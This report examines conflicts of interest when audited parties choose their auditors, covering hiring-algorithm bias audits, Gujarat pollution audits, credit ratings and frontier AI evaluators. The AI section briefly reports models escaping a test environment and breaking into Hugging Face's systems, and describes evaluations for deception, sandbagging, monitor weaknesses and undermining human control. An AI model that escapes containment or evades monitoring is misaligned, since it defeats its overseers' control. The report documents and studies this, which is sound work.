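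Vendors may influence the choice of auditor in a less visible way, by controlling access to data. Auditors usually need data that only the vendor holds, and *Auditing Work* raises the concern that developers may prefer to share it with auditors who portray their systems positively. One auditor interviewed described the vendor as its only adversary and said it had to be "kind of aggressive" to get the data it wanted. Two others said that non-disclosure agreements between clients and vendors had blocked their access.

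### Why keeping the same auditor proves little

Gerchick and colleagues list 13 reports from 2023 that had a counterpart in 2024, and almost all of them had the same auditor in both years. One might expect employers to change auditors often if they were shopping for better results.

| Auditor in 2023 and 2024 | Pairs of reports |
|---|---|
| Same named auditor | 11 |
| Different auditor | 1 |
| Auditor not named | 1 |

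The exception was Covey's tool, whose auditor changed from Conductor AI to Idiro Analytics. The reason is unknown, but an ordinary one such as price or availability could explain the change.

This is evidence against clients publishing a bad result and then looking for a friendlier auditor the next year, but it does not rule out a lenient first choice. If all 13 clients had interviewed three auditors in 2023 and hired the most lenient, they would have had no reason to leave in 2024, and the table would look much the same. It would also look the same if they had all hired the cheapest auditor, or the strictest, and been satisfied with the work.

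A client could also have changed auditors before publishing anything, in which case the dataset would show only one auditor for it. The 13 pairs leave out clients that stopped publishing after their first audit, who may include some of the least satisfied.

An auditor that has already negotiated access to a vendor's data and learned how a client keeps its records can repeat the work more cheaply, while a new one may have to start over. Auditors described having trouble getting data, so the expense of switching could by itself explain why 11 of the 13 stayed.

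If clients with a low ratio in 2023 kept their auditors as often as other clients did, that would be better evidence against shopping than the overall figure. Researchers could check this with the public dataset, which contains the ratios and most of the auditors' names, but only one change of auditor is known, which is too few to learn much from yet.

### Records that could settle the question

Researchers could look for manipulation in published audit results. If nobody is withholding or adjusting results, about as many audits should have a lowest ratio just below 0.8 as just above it. Withholding and adjusting would each change this pattern differently, as in these invented figures.

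| What happened | Lowest ratio 0.75 to 0.79 | Lowest ratio 0.80 to 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody hid or adjusted anything | 10 audits | 12 audits |
| Clients withheld most of the low results | 2 audits | 12 audits |
| Someone adjusted most of the low results upwards | 2 audits | 20 audits |

Withholding bad audits leaves a gap in the published ratios below 0.8, while adjusting results also creates a cluster just above it. A single audit such as PwC's, whose lowest ratio was 0.81, is not evidence of adjustment, because some honest audits will also fall just above 0.8. Even a clear cluster would not prove dishonesty. Vendors know about the four-fifths rule, and a vendor that improved its tool until every group's ratio reached 0.8 would produce the same pattern as an auditor that picked convenient data. Testing for these patterns would also require more than the 116 audits in the dataset, since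 many of those share results and only some have a lowest ratio near 0.8.

To find withheld audits, someone would have to compare the audits that clients commissioned with those they published. Gerchick and colleagues identified only 11 auditors, so DCWP could learn a good deal by asking those firms for lists of their LL 144 clients and the audit results, which would be much easier than questioning thousands of employers. This approach would miss employers that never hired an auditor and those whose auditors have never had a report published.

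Detecting audit shopping would require more detailed records, such as auditors' proposals that the client rejected, contracts that ended early, and drafts that the client replaced. Researchers could measure leniency directly by giving several auditors the same applicant data and comparing the ratios they calculate. If the results were nearly identical, a client would gain little by shopping around, at least once it had chosen which data to supply.

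Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register a compliant audit with the city before they start using a tool. This would reveal which employers registered an audit but did not post it. It would not reveal an earlier audit that an employer had paid for and discarded, unless employers also had to register each audit when they hired the auditor, before anyone knew the result.

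## What happens in other industries when the audited party picks and pays the auditor?

Nobody has systematically rechecked the audits that New York employers published, so their accuracy is unknown. Researchers have done such checks in other industries. In the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors, the auditors reported that about 85 percent of readings were within the legal limits. Independent teams that measured the same pollutants at the same factories found that 56 percent were. Most of that gap disappeared when someone other than the factories assigned the auditors, paid them and checked their work.

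A client that picks its own auditor can get a flattering result in two ways. It can try several honest auditors and publish only the best result, or it can find an auditor that is lenient in order to win its business. Economists who study credit ratings call the client's behaviour "rating shopping" and the assessor's leniency "rating catering". The two need different remedies, because making clients publish every result would expose shopping but would not help if all the results were too generous.

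### How honest auditors can produce inflated results

Suppose that auditors make honest mistakes and pass 20 percent of bad products. A company that takes a bad product to three auditors has a 49 percent chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting at least one pass. If it publishes only the pass, the public sees a favourable audit by an auditor that acted honestly.

The table shows how this affects what a published pass means. The last column assumes that half of all products are good, that auditors pass 80 percent of the good ones, and that every company tries the same number of auditors.

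| Auditors tried | Chance that a bad product gets at least one pass | Chance that a product with a published pass is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 36% | 73% |
| 3 | 49% | 67% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% |

If a company had to publish all its results, a reader who saw one pass and two fails could work out that the product had only a 20 percent chance of being good.

These figures assume that the auditors' mistakes are independent. If all three used the same flawed method on the same data, they would make the same mistake, and the company would gain nothing by trying more than one. Shopping therefore helps the company most when auditors often disagree. Skreta and Veldkamp reached a similar conclusion in a 2009 model of credit ratings. They assumed that rating agencies report honestly, and found that noisier ratings give sellers more opportunity to shop and to take advantage of naive investors.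 The fixed formula in New York's LL 144 leaves auditors less room to disagree once the client has chosen the data.

Investors who know about rating shopping can only partly protect themselves. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) presents a model in which sellers disclose any rating that investors know exists, presumably because investors would assume the worst about a hidden one. Sellers can hide a bad rating only when investors are unsure whether it exists. Even if investors correctly discount for this on average, they learn less about each investment from the published ratings and make worse decisions.

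### Why an auditor might be lenient

It is generous to assume that auditors are honest when the client decides who gets the work. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a rating agency that has imperfect information about whether an investment is good. The agency proposes a rating to the issuer (the company or bank selling the investment), and the issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. An unfavourable rating may therefore earn the agency nothing, while a favourable one earns a fee but damages the agency's reputation if the investment later fails.

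Suppose the fee is $500,000 and a failure would cost the agency $10 million in future business. If a bad investment has a 10 percent chance of failing, giving it a good rating costs the agency $1 million on average, which is more than the fee, so the agency does better by rating it honestly. If the chance is 3 percent, the average cost is $300,000, and the agency does better by inflating the rating.

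In the model, rating agencies inflate ratings more when the risk to their reputation is low and when many investors take ratings at face value, as in a boom. They also inflate more for issuers that bring repeat business or large deals. By the same logic, reputation might restrain hiring auditors less than rating agencies, because a hiring tool does not default as a bond can, and rejected applicants may never find out that an audit was too favourable.

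Bolton and colleagues found that, over a wide range of assumptions, two credit rating agencies served the market less well than one because the issuer could shop between them. Camanho, Deb and Liu (2010), in *Credit Rating and Competition*, also found that competing agencies inflate ratings more than a monopoly would. In an earlier model by Bolton and colleagues, however, competition made banks more honest when advising on their own products, because honesty helped them stand out from their rivals.

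If issuers had to pay before seeing the rating, the agency in the model would have no reason to inflate it. Issuers could still hide bad ratings, so Bolton and colleagues would also require disclosure of every rating an agency produces. They add that an agency paid in advance may put less effort into getting the rating right, so someone might need to oversee its methods.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

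The best evidence on these incentives comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The state's High Court had introduced pollution audits in 1996 because government inspections were not working well. Each year, plants with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor, who visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

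The written rules for auditors were stricter than New York's. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify firms that filed false reports.

Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

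The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for 233 randomly chosen plants, while another 240 continued to hire and pay their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the average cost of a proper audit.
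- Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

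Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. The researchers did not use those results to pay or discipline anyone. The table shows the approximate share of all readings, air and water combined, that were within the legal limits, based on the researchers' regression estimates.

| System | According to the auditors | According to the backchecks | Gap |
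|---|---|---|---|
| Plant hires and pays the auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Assigned auditor, central fund and backchecks | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system therefore removed about 80 percent of the false reports of compliance.

The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit. At plants that hired their own auditors, 73 percent of the readings for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. The backchecks found only 19 percent of readings in that range and 59 percent above the limit, compared with 7 percent above it in the audits. The auditors had apparently been making numbers up, because the backchecks would have found the same cluster if plants were cleaning up just enough to comply. Investigators could check a cluster of New York impact ratios just above 0.8 in the same way, by repeating the measurements.

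Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading complied under the new system than under the old one. The difference therefore cannot be due to better auditors joining the new system. The extra income alone cannot explain it either, because a firm working under both systems had that money whichever plant it was auditing.

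### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system than at the others. Most of the difference was in water pollution. The estimated fall in air pollution was small and could easily have been due to chance.

The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which cut their pollution but often remained above the limits. This is probably because plants only slightly over the limit had little reason to fear an accurate report. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

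The size of the average fall depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. Limiting the influence of the top 1 percent of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were real, because those plants had long records of violations and their other samples were also very dirty.

They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, but warn that these figures rely on strong assumptions.

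### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment cannot show how much each part contributed, because every plant in the new system had random assignment of auditors, the central fund and backchecks together. The sample of 473 plants was too small to test each part separately.

Accuracy pay is a partial exception because it started a year later. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests the bonus made the reports more accurate, but the evidence is weaker than that for the main result because something else might have changed at the same time.

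Backchecks may also have improved accuracy on their own. Late in the experiment, auditors who had recently had a reading checked became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that checks could happen there too.

Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the reform depended on each other. Without backchecks, an auditor could accept the higher fee and still make up the readings, or take money from the plant for a good report. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract business despite the checks. Randomly assigned auditors might still skip laboratory tests if their fees were too low to cover them. This reasoning is plausible but is not an experimental result, and a government that copied only the central fund could not count on an 80 percent drop in false reports.

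The reform improved the audits that plants submitted but did little about missing ones, so the regulator still had to find the plants that avoided being audited. In the first year, 70 percent of the plants in the new system submitted an audit, compared with 74 percent of the others. In the second year, the figures were 70 and 64 percent, and neither difference was statistically significant. Plants that did not submit an audit risked closure, and they usually claimed that the requirement did not apply to them. The researchers found signs that, under the old system, especially dirty plants were among those that did not submit.

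The experiment ran for only two years in one state, mostly at textile plants. Over a longer period, auditors might have learned to collude with the people checking them.

### Credit ratings before the 2008 crisis

Credit ratings can be used to test whether clients shop among honest assessors or whether assessors lower their standards. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) studied collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool loans or bonds and divide the right to their payments into slices called tranches. The safest tranches usually had the top rating, AAA. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the two largest agencies, Moody's and S&P, gave AAA ratings to huge amounts of CDO debt that later lost value.

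If the agencies had been honest and issuers had simply hidden bad ratings, tranches rated AAA by both agencies should have been safer than those rated AAA by only one, because some issuers with one AAA rating would have failed to get a second. Investors seem to have believed this, since they accepted lower returns on tranches with two ratings. But in a sample of 2,790 CDOs, the AAA tranches with two ratings defaulted more often than those with one.

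Griffin and colleagues then obtained the details of both agencies' calculations for 716 CDOs. The agencies' estimates of how likely the underlying assets were to default differed by 30 percent on average, and their estimates of how closely those defaults would be linked differed by 57 percent. Yet they almost always agreed on the final rating. Of the debt that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, 96 percent was rated AAA by both.

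The agencies reached agreement by adjusting their models' results. When Moody's model allowed 10 percent more of a CDO to be AAA than S&P's did, S&P raised the amount it rated AAA by about 7 percent. When S&P's assumptions were more generous by the same amount, Moody's raised its AAA amount by 3.5 percent.

The agencies were more likely to later downgrade the CDOs that had received larger upward adjustments. Those CDOs should have done well if the agencies had good reasons for the adjustments, such as information that their models ignored. The downgrades therefore suggest that the agencies were relaxing their standards to keep up with each other, although the study was not an experiment and the deals may have differed in other ways.

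Griffin and colleagues point out that shopping and catering overlap, because an agency has a reason to be lenient only if the client can go elsewhere. Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager, told the commission that investigated the financial crisis that he had refused to rate a questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and got the two AAA ratings they wanted.

Shopping may matter more in other markets. Griffin and colleagues cite research by Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann that found some signs of it among corporate bonds near the boundary of investment grade, the level that many investors require. A slightly better rating is worth most to a company near that boundary, just as a slightly better impact ratio is worth most to an employer near 0.8.

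Later rules may have reduced catering more than shopping. Since 2013, the European Union has required issuers of these complex securities to obtain and disclose at least two ratings, and agencies must send their ratings to a public database. Karimov, Kara and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior*, examined 12,469 tranches sold in Europe between 1998 and 2018. After the reforms, investors no longer treated complete agreement among the agencies as a sign of risk, but signs of shopping remained, especially for tranches with fewer published ratings. An issuer with three ratings could still publish two and hide the worst one.

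This evidence is indirect, because Karimov and colleagues inferred shopping and catering from the returns that investors demanded. They also cannot tell whether the rules or the experience of the crisis changed investors' minds.

### Company accounts and car emissions tests

Companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit their financial statements, but these accountants are much more regulated than auditors of hiring algorithms. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed research on audits in several industries and found that selling other services to audit clients can be a problem. The best-known case is Enron, an energy company whose accounts overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned consulting fees from Enron and feared losing a lucrative client. One case can't show how common this is, but a 2014 study by Causholli, Chambers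 and Payne found lower-quality audits where clients were willing to buy other services from their auditor later.

Raji and colleagues also warn that companies can shop around for a favourable auditor when standards leave room for different opinions. One study they cite is about companies trying to avoid a "going concern" opinion, an auditor's warning that a business may not survive. Such shopping is harder to prove than false pollution readings, because an investigator can measure the same chimney again but usually cannot find out what opinion a rejected accountant would have given.

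Car emissions tests are closer to the pollution audits, because each car either meets the standard or does not. In some places, drivers choose which private garage tests their car. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, found that drivers were less likely to return to a garage that had failed their car. Garages that compete for drivers therefore have a reason to be lenient. In their review, Raji and colleagues cite this study among several and describe the result as a race to the bottom.

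Another study in the review found that garages with more opportunities to sell drivers other services were more likely to pass cars that did not meet the standards. In theory, a garage that sells other services could benefit from failing a car, since it may then need repairs, or from passing it to keep the customer happy. The second incentive seems to have been stronger in the emissions tests. LL 144 auditors that also sell help with reducing bias have a similar mix of incentives.

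In a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, monitors were more lenient towards businesses they had inspected before. Keeping the same auditor may therefore make audits less strict as well as cheaper.

### When reputation holds auditors back

An auditor that loses its reputation may lose business, so some auditors have a reason to resist pressure from clients. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. Some plants apparently valued a credible report, but too few to keep auditors honest across the market.

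Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors publicly recognized for accuracy produced more accurate work than others, especially when they had conflicts of interest. Recognition may give auditors a reputation to protect, or it may go to auditors who were already careful. Raji and colleagues also describe a study of reports that independent experts wrote for companies facing a takeover. The chance to sell those companies other services did not lower the quality of the reports, so a conflict of interest does not always distort the result.

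Reputation should be a stronger check on auditors when their mistakes are likely to be discovered. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the work of firms that audit public companies. Some foreign governments did not let the board inspect auditors in their countries, and researchers found that those auditors did worse work than the ones it could inspect. Another study found that the inspections drove some lower-quality auditors out of the market. The board keeps certain problems confidential if the firm fixes them within 12 months, so firms can protect their reputations by improving.

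The threat of losing a licence seems to deter auditors less when nobody checks their reports. Gujarat's regulator could always disqualify dishonest auditors, but false reports were still common.

### When paid auditors stay accurate

Raji and colleagues compared 13 types of audit, from organic food labels to nursing home inspections. In six, the audited business chose and paid an outside auditor. All six required auditors to have accreditation from an official body, and two also required them to rotate among clients. New York requires neither accreditation nor rotation for its audits of hiring algorithms.

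| System | Who chooses and pays the auditor? | Must auditors have official approval? | Does anyone check the auditors' work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the reform | The plant | Yes | Very little |
| Gujarat after the reform | Researchers, using a central fund | Yes | Yes, 20% of readings |
| US public companies | The company | Yes | Yes, through PCAOB inspections |
| LL 144 | The employer or vendor | No | Rarely |

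The first two rows suggest that approval alone is not enough, because the same certified firms reported differently under the two systems. Studies of professional licensing also suggest this. Raji and colleagues found mixed evidence that licences improve quality, and several studies found that stricter or looser requirements made no meaningful difference to the quality of accountants.

The evidence for checking auditors' work is stronger. Checks were part of the reforms that succeeded in Gujarat, and they seem to have improved company audits even though companies still choose and pay their auditors. A regulator that cannot choose the auditors may therefore still be able to make audits more accurate by checking them. But the accounting studies compared auditors that may have differed in other ways, and no experiment has tested checks alone against checks combined with independent payment.

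Clear standards also make it harder for auditors to reach whatever judgement suits the client. When Belgium adopted more rule-based procedures for financial audits, auditors made fewer errors and became more independent of their clients. In a study of food safety, inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed about how to apply the health code 60 percent of the time, but training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent. Rules that are too detailed, however, can encourage auditors to tick boxes without looking for unusual problems.

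Auditors also need to see more than the client wants to show them. Raji and colleagues describe an analysis that found PwC's audits of other businesses had missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews before the auditors got to them. An independent auditor could also miss violations if the client controlled what it saw.

The evidence for requiring clients to change auditors is mixed. A study of US accounting firms found few benefits from rotating the partner in charge of an audit, though companies corrected their past accounts more often in the two years after a change. A new partner may notice old mistakes but also has to learn the client's business. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive.

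Some governments do the audits themselves. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing systems in *Public vs Private Bodies* and found that public bodies tended to be more involved where mistakes could cause severe harm and where auditors needed sensitive information, as in nuclear cybersecurity. Private auditors can often adapt more quickly to demand, but when clients choose their auditors, the auditors have an incentive to be lenient so that they are hired again. The comparison describes how governments divide the work, not which arrangement produces the most accurate audits.

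## Who chooses and pays the evaluators of frontier AI models?

Companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, choose most of their outside evaluators, much as employers in New York choose their bias auditors. Payment is less of a factor, because some of the best-known evaluators take no fee from the companies they assess. But evaluators can do little without access to a company's unreleased models, internal records and computing power, and the company decides how much access they get.

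*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers control the terms of an evaluation whether they pay for it or only agree to it. Developers largely decide what evaluators test, who does the testing and what the public sees. New agreements in the autumn of 2026 gave evaluators more control, mainly over what they publish.

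### What outside evaluators do

Evaluators try to find out whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, whether it might act against its developer's intentions, and whether the developer's safeguards would stop it. Outside groups tested GPT-5 on hacking, planning laboratory work, deception and completing long tasks without help, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI gave some testers versions with fewer safeguards, because testers learn little about what a model can do when it refuses to answer. Some could also read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, to look for signs that it was deliberately underperforming.

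Outsiders sometimes check a developer's tests instead of running their own. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI retrained it to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few groups outside the big companies could repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside groups to review its methods. It adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

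Even when evaluators run their own tests, they may rely heavily on what the developer tells them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that specialises in evaluating AI models, assessed how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. Anthropic supplied much of the evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also had ten business days of access to the model to run a few tests of its own, including one based on a contest to train a small language model quickly.

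Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Such tests miss anything that goes wrong earlier, while the developer is training the model or its own staff are using it. They also don't cover the company's procedures, such as whether anyone responds when a monitoring system flags bad behaviour.

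### Who pays for the work

Outside evaluations differ in who funds the evaluator and in whether the developer has to cooperate.

| Type of evaluation | Who pays the evaluator | Who decides on access | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned by the developer | The developer | The developer | Accenture's work for Anthropic |
| Invited but unpaid | Usually donors | The developer | METR at Anthropic, Transluce at OpenAI |
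| By a government institute | Taxpayers | The developer, by voluntary agreement | UK AI Security Institute |
| Without the developer's cooperation | Donors, universities or others | Nobody, but only public models are available | Public research on released models |

In November 2025 OpenAI said that it offered all its outside assessors payment, either in money or in free use of its models, and that some declined. It also said that no payment depended on the result. Paying regardless of the result avoids the problem in Bolton and colleagues' model of credit ratings, where an agency was paid only if the issuer liked the rating. But an evaluator that hopes for more work still has a reason to please the developer.

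METR is the clearest example of an evaluator that takes no such fees. It won support in 2024 from the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding programme, and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR took no payment for its evaluation of Mythos 5.1 or for a longer assessment at Anthropic that autumn, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

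Anthropic did give METR free tokens for that assessment, most of which METR used to analyse data. AI companies charge for their models by the token, a unit of text. Free tokens are worth less to an evaluator than a fee, since it cannot pay salaries with them, but they still leave it dependent on the developer. In classifying evaluation projects, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, count a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls, but free credits only partly so, because the company that provides them can take them away.

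Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has more ties to the industry. It has a monitoring product called Watcher and has done several joint research projects with OpenAI, including a test of OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme. Joint research can help an evaluator better understand the systems it assesses. But if developers also buy Watcher, Apollo will have mixed incentives, like those of auditors of hiring algorithms who also sell their clients help with reducing bias.

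The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it doesn't need a developer's money, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the institute and its American counterpart as voluntary. A developer that disliked the institute's results could presumably stop inviting it, whereas a state pollution inspector in Gujarat could close a factory.

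Researchers who work without a developer's cooperation can choose their own tests and publish what they find, but they can usually test only models that are already public, and often cannot see how those models work inside. Adan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that these researchers also risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats.

### How the terms changed between 2024 and 2026

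In 2024, people who followed AI safety complained that companies made little use of outside evaluators. METR had done some early tests under confidentiality agreements and without the access it thought a proper evaluation needed. It warned people not to assume it officially oversaw the leading companies. Some in the industry thought no outside group could yet do a full audit, while METR's staff thought companies' reluctance to share access was the bigger obstacle.

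By 2025 evaluators were getting more access. When METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports that year, it received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. But developers kept control over publication. In excerpts from that November, OpenAI's standard contract required evaluators to get the company's written approval before publishing anything, and treated results from unreleased models as confidential.

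Anthropic had similar power over some of METR's work until well into 2026. It could edit METR's summary of the Mythos 5.1 evaluation, although METR approved the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but readers would not normally learn of one that a company had vetoed.

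Evaluators then began working inside the companies. In an embedded assessment, they have nearly the same access as the developer's own staff and usually work in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first one to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The employee found several that Anthropic had not known about.

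An accident at OpenAI then made the idea more urgent. During internal testing, its models escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the models had done. The investigators could not question the model involved or get direct access to relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

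In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access." Both companies signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic chose METR as an evaluator after METR had already reviewed several of its risk reports. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), a METR team now has employee-like access and will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto those reports but can require narrow redactions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies the six-person team with equipment and workspace.

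Anthropic likened the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison describes the team's access better than it describes how the team was chosen. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot decide which ones to admit, whereas METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

Anthropic says independent evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's separate funding helps it meet the financial requirement. The operational requirement is harder for embedded evaluators to meet in full because they use the company's systems and often its equipment.

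Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early talks with Hugging Face. Its other evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish. Kalkar and colleagues use the Accenture arrangement as an example of evaluation that a developer commissions and pays for. The label "independent evaluator" therefore covers quite different relationships, even within one company.

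METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much redaction can matter even when the developer has no say over the conclusions. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, did about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

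METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. If METR had lacked that right, readers might have assumed that the published evidence was all or most of what it had seen.

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers move faster. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about them, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work. There is no sign that Anthropic removed evidence because it was unfavourable, but outsiders cannot check this.

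### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its embedded assessors. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the most detailed account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff will examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. They can use a handful of models, including at least one otherwise available only to OpenAI's staff, and read selected tests and a large number of past transcripts.

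| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which must also approve each staff member |
| Who sets the scope? | Anthropic controls the access, which it calls employee-like | The two agreed it in advance, and OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| Who pays? | METR took no payment for its autumn assessment. Anthropic supplied tokens, equipment and workspace | Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
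| What can the developer remove or hold back? | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| Can the evaluator publish a negative finding? | Yes, though perhaps without the evidence for it | Yes, if it concerns a released model |

The restriction on internal-only models could hide important results. If Transluce tested four released models and one internal model and found serious deception only in the internal one, its public report would contain just the four reassuring results. The restriction applies to both good and bad results, so OpenAI cannot use it to select the favourable ones, but readers would not know whether a missing result was good or bad.

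OpenAI could not keep such a result from everyone, because Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Transluce can also appeal to that committee if it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions. It will report publicly what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

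Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, or about 100 person-weeks if they are all full-time. They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during use inside the company, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

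*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo has less freedom to publish what employees say. If an engineer told Apollo that someone had switched off a monitoring system for a week, Apollo could report it only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions.

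METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for bad behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI chose the run, but METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within it.

Goodfire is the least like an auditor. Its researchers will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's staff improve safety, though they will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI might still buy it one day, which is a potential conflict of interest for an assessor.

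Several AI safety researchers thought these terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Even Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

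OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the list. The access is still greater than most outside evaluators had a year earlier, and the restrictions are unusually public. Employers in New York do not have to disclose what their auditors asked for but did not get.

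### Proposed standards for independence

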